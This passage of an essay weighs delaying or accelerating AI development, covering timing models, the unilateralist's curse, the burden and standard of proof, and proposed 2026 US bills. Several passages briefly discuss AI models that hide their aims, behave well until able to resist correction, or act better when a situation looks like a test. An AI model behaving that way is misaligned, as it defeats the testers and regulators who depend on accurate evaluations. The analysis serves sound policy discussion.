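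The same problem limits what we can learn about delay from any of these figures. Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, and he notes that he leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. Someone who would accept a 29% risk over never having AI should still wait a year if that cuts the risk to 28%, because at that level of risk a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by only about half a percentage point.

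### Bostrom on when to launch

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) worked out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since 170,000 people die every day without it. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that limit would be 33%.

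These limits again compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the answer is zero or negative, it is best to launch immediately.

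| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

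The longest waits make sense when safety research goes moderately well. Waiting is mostly pointless if the research achieves almost nothing, and it needn't last long if the research goes very well.

These results depend heavily on *m*₀. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, because people who die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year live another 40 years on average. But most people die in old age, and only about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.7% raises the best wait from eight months to about twelve years. Twelve years is somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but eight months is much too short.

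Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the actual system, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and pausing before using it widely. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for about 16 months. Christiano also expected time to be most useful close to dangerous AI. But the burst is an assumption, and without it there is less reason to hurry towards AGI.

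The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want an earlier launch. Self-interest doesn't settle the matter, though. Häggström mentions in *full speed ahead* that he is 58, yet he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis and doesn't recommend a particular policy. He warns that a pause could backfire if it came too early and made people unwilling to pause again, if it exempted military projects, or if it became permanent.

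Someone who cares more about humanity's survival than their own can ignore ordinary deaths and count only the other extinction risks that build up during a delay. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared those risks with the risk from AI, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a few per cent chance of extinction from AI. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks, which worried Binder because some of them may be deciding.

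### What the extra time is used for

Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would lower the risk. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly change it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, shows how much the case for delay depends on the size of the reduction. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a company first puts all its compute into safety research and then resumes development, reaching each milestone up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%. That 67-point drop is about 90 times the reduction needed to justify a year's delay.

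The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including how productive safety research is. Gan calculates that if all compute went to safety, halving the danger would take 2.9 months. If the research were less than 57% as productive as that, no policy could keep the monthly risk under the scenario's limit without delaying AI by more than a year. A delay would achieve much less if safety researchers got no extra staff or compute, and it could even do harm, because people would be exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous.

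Companies may also be able to lower the risk without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the same kind of scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is less dangerous to begin with, without delaying any new capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Supporters of a delay should therefore count only the reduction in risk beyond what companies could achieve by devoting more chips to safety research.

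The case for that spending is strong even if future people don't count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US produces per person in a year. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, he finds that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. An accelerationist who wants AI for its cures could support this spending, since much of it needn't slow AI down.

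### Learning from use

Barnett thinks delay adds little safety because technologies become safe through use. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia improved after many people used them and engineers fixed the problems that appeared. He thinks AI models have improved in the same way, and in doubtful cases he favours a "presumption of liberty". One commenter called this an odd argument for going faster, since people find it easier to adapt to gradual change.

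Economic models can support either side. Gan cites one by Joshua Gans in which learning from use generally favours faster adoption. Jones cites another, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which it can be best to delay a technology if its harms are irreversible.

After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers fix the other planes. If AI systems took permanent control, nobody could fix them. Learning from use can still prevent such a disaster if dangerous systems fail in small ways first. The swarm of AI agents that alarmed Amodei was a failure that people survived and could learn from, though it also shows that use hadn't yet made the models reliable. The worst case is a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Barnett sees no evidence that today's models are deceiving anyone in this way, and says a mere logical possibility is a poor basis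 for policy. But a model that was good at hiding its aims would leave little evidence, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

### Speeding up some kinds of AI and not others

If the benefits and dangers came from different kinds of AI, people could speed up one and slow down the other. Bostrom called this general idea differential technological development. Guy Raveh suggested a version of it in a comment on Barnett's post. He argued that most of AI's scientific advances so far had come from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while most of the problems had come from large language models.

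Barnett disagrees, and expects AlphaFold to do much less for health than general AI agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He thinks general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful.

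He may well be right that specialised tools can't replace general AI, but they could still reduce the number of people who die during a delay. If they could prevent a quarter of deaths by themselves, the break-even for delaying general AI by a year would fall from 0.73 to 0.55 percentage points. A treatment that slowed ageing would lower it much more. In Bostrom's example, such a treatment cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%, and fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait without the treatment.

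Safety can also be a reason to speed up language models. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that if language models are easier to align than whatever might replace them, a safety-minded researcher could reduce the risk by helping them reach superintelligence first. The essay illustrates this with numbers it calls arbitrary. The argument also works only if the alternative is a real competitor. If language models are going to get there first anyway, speeding them up only leaves less time to make them safe.

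## Who has to prove what

Companies and governments have to decide how fast AI should advance without knowing how much safer a delay would make it. Their decision then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply the evidence and loses if it is insufficient. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be.

English and American courts distinguish between who has to prove a claim and how strong the proof must be. In a civil case, the person who sues usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The side bringing the case bears the burden in both, but the prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard.

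A law on AI could combine any burden of proof with any standard of proof. It could require a company to show that its model is probably safe, which puts the burden on the company but sets a low standard. Or it could let the company release anything until a regulator proves beyond reasonable doubt that the model is dangerous. People who argue about AI often say who should have the burden but not what standard they should meet, so "companies must prove their models safe" could mean anything from a week of testing to a mathematical proof.

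### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who accuses a company of dangerous acceleration claims both that the company speeds up AI and that faster AI is harmful. The company often replies that its models are safe, which is a separate claim.

Showing that a company speeds up AI requires estimating what others would have done without it, and when. Whether faster AI is harmful depends on the risks and benefits of powerful AI, and on how well people would use the extra time if AI developed more slowly. Showing that a model is safe requires tests of that model and information about how the company trained it and will use it.

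Evidence for one claim may not settle the others. A company could show that its model is safe to sell, then use the revenue to build a dangerous model sooner. A chatbot from a company years behind the frontier could harm its users without speeding up AI research.

People on both sides still confuse one claim with another. A critic may treat good reasons to fear superhuman AI as evidence that a particular paper brought it closer. An accelerationist may conclude that faster progress does no harm because nobody has shown that today's models are dangerous, although the harm people fear most would come from later models. A company may defend a risky release by saying that a rival would have done the same. If that is true, the release changed little, but that doesn't make the model any safer.

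It makes sense for the accuser to estimate the acceleration, since few people can prove that they had no effect. A developer is better placed to show that its model is safe, because it has the model, the training records and the engineers. Most disputes about the burden of proof concern whether faster AI is harmful, and neither side has special access to evidence about that.

### Conjecture's demand for an overwhelming case

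In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture's staff compare advancing capabilities for the sake of safety to stealing for a good cause. Most people accept that theft is occasionally necessary, but they want much better evidence than usual before agreeing that it is necessary in a particular case. Conjecture's staff think the case for advancing capabilities should likewise be "overwhelming", not just convincing, because there are incentives to do such work and any group can do it alone.

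Capabilities work brings investment, publications and prestige, so people will look hard for arguments in its favour and find some even when the work is harmful. Suppose, for example, that a researcher thinks a certain capabilities project has a 20% chance of improving safety on balance. If it would improve safety, there is a 90% chance that someone produces a plausible argument for it. If it wouldn't, the incentives still make that chance 60%. On hearing such an argument, the researcher should raise the 20% estimate only to 27%. Without the incentives, the chance of a plausible argument for a project that wouldn't improve safety might be only 10%, and hearing one would then raise the estimate to 69%.

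Shah doubted that these incentives affect the people Conjecture was addressing. At the two places where he had done alignment research, he said, people worried about contributing to a disaster and gained status among their peers by working on safety. He thought much more effort had gone into arguments for caution than into arguments for speed. Conjecture's staff replied that alignment researchers are also exposed to incentives outside their field, where capabilities work pays better. One commenter said he felt that pull and used a lot of willpower to resist the wish to believe that AI was safe. Nobody had evidence about how common either experience was.

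Shah also objected to the demand itself. In the argument over overhangs, he wished people would support their claims instead of "flatly asserting" them and then talking about burdens of proof. Another commenter felt uneasy about Anthropic's plan but, after thinking it through, expected it to do more good than harm. Conjecture's staff answered that such a plan "seems pretty bad unless proven otherwise".

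Shah is right that a demand for scrutiny can't replace an estimate of the harm. If someone profits from speed, that is a reason to discount their arguments and have someone independent check them. But it doesn't determine how good the evidence has to be.

### The unilateralist's curse

Conjecture's other reason concerns groups that can act without anyone else's consent, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

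Suppose ten groups have each discovered the same training method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group thinks carefully, but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing would be good. The chance that all ten keep it secret is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Because one publication is enough to do the harm, the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone, and the chance that the method gets published is about 65%.

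| Number of groups | Chance that one acts if each errs 1% of the time | If each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |

For ten groups to be as reliable together as one group that errs 10% of the time, each has to cut its error rate to about 1%. This is a better argument for a high standard than the comparison with theft, because it shows roughly how high the standard should be. The groups could also decide by majority vote, in which case each could have a 10% error rate and the chance that six or more of the ten were wrong would be about one in 7,000.

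These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same evidence and misread it in the same way, the chance that one of them acts falls towards 10%. Commercial pressure raises that chance, because it makes each group more likely to err in favour of going ahead.

The curse is strongest when a single act, such as publication, can do all the damage. It is weaker for a company that adds a few hundred researchers to a large field, because that company adds only its share of the acceleration.

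Giving everyone a veto creates the reverse problem. If ten reviewers can each block a useful act, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it.

### Whether companies should prove their models safe

In 2023 Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, criticised a norm he saw taking hold among people who test models for dangerous abilities. Under this norm, everyone would treat a model as safe if the testers found nothing. Wasil wanted developers to supply evidence that their models were safe beyond reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials. A government or government-approved body would then review that evidence.

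Critics replied that a literal version of this would ban AI development, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. One expected a looser version to have little to do with safety. Companies might have to write a 6,000-page document, which only those with large compliance departments could manage, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. Another worried that strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let careless ones build powerful AI first.

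One sympathetic reader suggested calling it a "burden of evidence". He thought that, in practice, a company would report how hard it had tried to attack its own model and that it had found no problems. Wasil had a stronger standard in mind. He gave an almost complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions as an example of sufficient evidence, though he acknowledged that researchers didn't yet have concrete answers.

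Tests are especially weak evidence about a model that hides its aims. To catch it, testers have to outwit a capable system, which may be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive anyone. If regulators accepted only a fixed set of tests, companies would have little reason to work on such training. Regulators could avoid this by also accepting evidence about how a company trained its model.

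### A compromise on the forums

Another participant in these disputes asked who should bear the burden of proof before anyone knows whether a technology is dangerous. He argued that people would have missed out on a great deal of innovation if every inventor had needed to prove an invention safe first.

The reply divided the burden of proof between critics, who should have to show that a technology could be dangerous in principle, and makers, who should then have to show that their own product is safe. The person who proposed this thought critics had already done their part for AI, and cited surveys as evidence. He compared AI to nuclear technology, arguing that once physicists had shown that a chain reaction could cause a huge explosion, nobody needed to wait for Hiroshima, or even the first test, before asking the builders to show that an accident was unlikely.

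This compromise would not affect most inventions. Another participant could think of only a few past technologies that anyone had seriously expected to threaten humanity's existence: nuclear weapons, some research on biological weapons, and perhaps the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer.

The participant who had defended innovation found the compromise reasonable, but thought it favoured targeted rules over a pause. A pause seemed to him to require proof that AI in general can be safe, whereas a regulator like the one for medicines requires proof only for a particular product. One critic answered that today's large neural networks are dangerous as a class, and that nobody writes a separate treaty for each design of nuclear bomb. Another thought the difference was mostly in wording, because under either a pause with exceptions or a system of approvals, a developer cannot proceed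 until it has shown that its model is safe.

The compromise leaves open how much evidence critics need. A survey shows that many experts worry, which is a good reason to investigate. Someone who wants a costly rule also needs to know how large the danger is, and the survey is weaker evidence of that.

People have had a similar argument about safety research. One person thought that anyone who claims they can make a very dangerous system safe should have to prove it. Another agreed for companies making that claim about a specific model. But he thought the history of technology justifies presuming that research on real safety problems is useful, because engineers usually solve hard problems by solving easier ones first. His critic asked whether a system that keeps learning is comparable to rockets, which he had used as an example. If it isn't, that history is weak support for the presumption.

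### Barnett's presumption of liberty

Barnett starts from the opposite default, a presumption of liberty, so those who want to slow AI down have to show that the delay would do enough good. His best reason is that making a whole society cautious requires force. Governments have to forbid experiments that people would otherwise choose to run, and the freedom to run them has lifted billions of people out of poverty.

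He is also sceptical of the general rule that people should take more care as they approach an event with enormous consequences. He says he can't find a historical case that clearly vindicated it, and he doubts that the world would have been better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly.

The obvious objection is that liberty usually covers risks people take with their own lives, whereas a company that builds a dangerous AI also endangers people who never agreed to it. The builder and the regulator therefore both impose something on others. Barnett's search through history also could not have found a disaster large enough to settle the question, because nobody would have survived to record it.

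His presumption isn't absolute, because he would accept a delay that cut the risk of extinction enough. He and Conjecture's staff could in principle agree on what to do if they agreed on the numbers, but they choose different defaults when the numbers are unknown.

### How the costs of error set the standard

Suppose that going ahead brings a gain *G* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster, and that the chance of disaster is *p*. Holding back brings neither. Going ahead is then worthwhile on average if

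(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

which is the same as

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| How large the loss is compared with the gain | Highest acceptable chance of disaster | How sure one must be of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% | 90% |
| 99 times | 1% | 99% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The standard of proof therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. This can explain why criminal courts demand so much certainty. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in eleven, or about 9%.

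Conjecture's essay addresses people who see more than a 10% chance that AI leads to catastrophe. By this rule, building AI at a 10% risk is a bad bet if the loss would be more than nine times the gain, and many people think human extinction would be far worse than that. But a single act of acceleration rarely determines whether anyone builds powerful AI. If a discovery brings AI forward by two weeks, *G* is two weeks of benefits and *p* is only the extra risk from having two weeks less to prepare. Someone could put the total risk at 30% and still think those two weeks add almost nothing to it. If only the lives of people alive today are counted, the rule gives the break-even of about 0.7 percentage points for a one-year delay.

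Holding back can be dangerous too. One reader of Conjecture's essay put the chance of catastrophe without artificial general intelligence (AGI) above 11%, because of war, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, and said he might prefer to take his chances with AGI. If waiting carries a risk *q* of an equally bad disaster that AI would have prevented, the limit rises to

(*G* + *qL*)/(*G* + *L*).

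If the loss is 99 times the gain and *q* is 11%, people should accept a risk from AI of up to about 12%. The reader's argument works only if AI would remove those other dangers. AI could also make some of them worse, for example by helping people build biological weapons.

The rule has no term for the burden of proof. Anyone with good estimates of *G*, *L* and *p* can use it to decide, which supports Shah's complaint. The burden matters when people can't agree on an estimate, and it also affects who looks for evidence. Suppose the loss is 99 times the gain and the chance of disaster is 0.5%. Going ahead is then worth half of *G* on average. A test that would use up a tenth of *G* but catch half of all disasters in time would raise that average to about 0.65 of *G*, so the developer should run it even though the risk was already below the 1% limit. A developer who can go ahead without the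 test may not bother, particularly if other people would bear most of the loss.

### Medicines, aircraft and the environment

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, one company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. A law passed the following year required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a limited time.

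In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept sending it back because she thought the evidence of safety was too weak. She didn't know that the drug harmed unborn children, so she would have had to let it through if the rules had required her to prove it was dangerous. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to show that the drug worked.

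The FDA can also be too slow, and people notice that mistake less, because patients who die without a drug seldom know that it could have saved them. Critics complain that it authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine nine days after Britain did. In the forum debate, one of Wasil's readers suggested aviation as a more popular model for AI regulation. Another replied that the FDA was the more honest comparison, since too much caution about medicine or AI could lead to deaths, while in aviation it mostly raises ticket prices.

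Checking a drug before sale is enough, because a drug that stays in the laboratory can't hurt the public. But AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and those models can speed up research or break into outside systems. A rule that covers only sales would not apply to this internal use.

American regulators require makers of large passenger aircraft to show that any catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because they know how often parts fail, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Even in aviation, the maker's evidence needs an independent check. Regulators had left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

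The precautionary principle from environmental policy has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed on in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This lowers the standard of proof for a regulator who wants to act, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions forbid everything, since regulation creates risks too. Barnett's concern about deaths during a delay is an example of that objection.

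### Company policies that act when tests show danger

AI companies have mostly set their own rules. METR's policy director explains the reasoning behind them in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). Like Anthropic's original scaling policy, these rules require stronger protections, or a pause, once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Up to 20 companies had agreed to write such policies by early 2025.

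These policies let people postpone the argument about whether AI is dangerous. Painter argues that people who think the danger is far off have no reason to object, because if they are right, the tests will find nothing and the company won't have to change anything. He also thinks the policies lead executives to hire more security and safety staff, since missing protections could one day delay a product.

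The outcome still depends on what the company has to show. If it can carry on until a test proves danger, the burden of proof is on the testers. Painter wants companies to meet a harder requirement. They would give a model increasingly difficult tasks until it fails, to establish an upper limit on its abilities. He worries that companies present reports that merely explore a model's abilities as if they established that limit.

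Upper limits on what a model can do get harder to establish as models improve. METR spent months designing research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours, and language models soon did about as well on them as the experts had done in their first two hours. By February 2026, Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer settle whether a model needed stronger protections. When tests are inconclusive, the company can release the model without those protections if testers have to prove they are needed, but has to add them first if it must prove they aren't. Anthropic took on that burden in May 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

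Painter also describes an escape clause for a company that thinks AI already poses an intolerable risk and that stopping would make things worse. The company could continue past its own limits if it warned the authorities and called for the state to intervene. A member of his audience took this to mean that once one company breaks its limits, the others may too. The company itself would judge whether the clause applies, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that it does.

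### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer looks for flaws in it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. Operators have to show that they have made the risks as low as reasonably practicable, so the burden is on them, but the standard is well short of proof. This answers the criticism that putting the burden of proof on companies must amount to a ban.

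Painter said in his talk that safety cases for AI then rested on inability, the claim that a model can't do the dangerous thing. He expected companies to need different arguments soon, for example that they would catch a capable model if it misbehaved, or that it wouldn't misbehave in the first place. Both are much harder to support, particularly for a model that behaves better when its situation looks like a test.

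A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company could easily make the same mistake after releasing ten models without a disaster.

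### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the first to sign. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

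The statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and sets a standard that no company could meet alone. Even a developer with excellent evidence would have to wait until most scientists accepted it. The statement also requires public support, which concerns consent more than safety. Supporters can defend both conditions with the decision rule, because extinction would be so much worse than a delay. Critics can reply that scientists may never agree about a system that nobody has built, so the ban could be permanent in practice.

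Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make the ban on superintelligence permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also create a cabinet department to police the industry. Good enough evidence would end the ban under the 2025 statement, but under the bill a developer with the same evidence would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

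### The American bills of 2026

In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the political mood in Washington then turned against regulation. CSIS sees a consensus forming on a lighter rule that would require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Companies would have to say how they will deal with danger without having to show that their models are safe.

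Three proposals in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act grew out of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft of June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defined, which implies that no law will demand certainty. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the two members introduced the core of the draft as a bill seven weeks later. The bill would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

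Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the burden of proof differently.

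| Bill | What the developer has to do | If the evidence about a model is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Undergo evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | The company can go ahead unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The company has to wait |
| SAFE AI | Let government staff test models before internal use or release, and meet the government's safety standards | The company has to wait if it hasn't met the standards, and otherwise the government has to find the model unacceptably dangerous |

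MONITOR comes closest to how the FDA treats medicines. Hashim and colleagues say that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it would change less than one might expect. The White House has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

SAFE AI uses more than one standard. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, as saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". A developer could meet that standard by testing carefully, even if some doubt about the model remained. In an emergency, the government would bear the burden of proof and could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended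 harm their models do to other people, which would give companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has asked about.

SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that deals with speed directly. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A regulator who set such a limit would have to be persuaded that faster AI is harmful, but wouldn't have to show that any particular model is unsafe. Companies could still dispute how fast their models' capabilities were growing, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic suggests there would be a lot of room for disagreement.

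It also matters who sets the standard, because a company that has to prove its models are safe can always succeed if it writes its own. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards and for independent auditors to check compliance. The letter also asked for more examination of models before companies use them internally, which a rule that covers only sales would miss.

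Other drafts are weaker or unfinished. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. If so, Anthropic's bill would leave the government with more to prove.

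None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. That protects people if the federal rule is weak, but it also gives every state something close to a veto, because a company that sells in every state may have to satisfy the strictest one. The accelerationists' complaint about dozens of rulebooks is strongest here, because at least one state will probably be too cautious, just as at least one of ten research groups will probably be too bold.

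Congress has passed none of these bills, and their timing may matter as much as their wording. Most of SAFE AI's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. Until then, the government could use its emergency power to stop a model, but only after showing that the model was dangerous.
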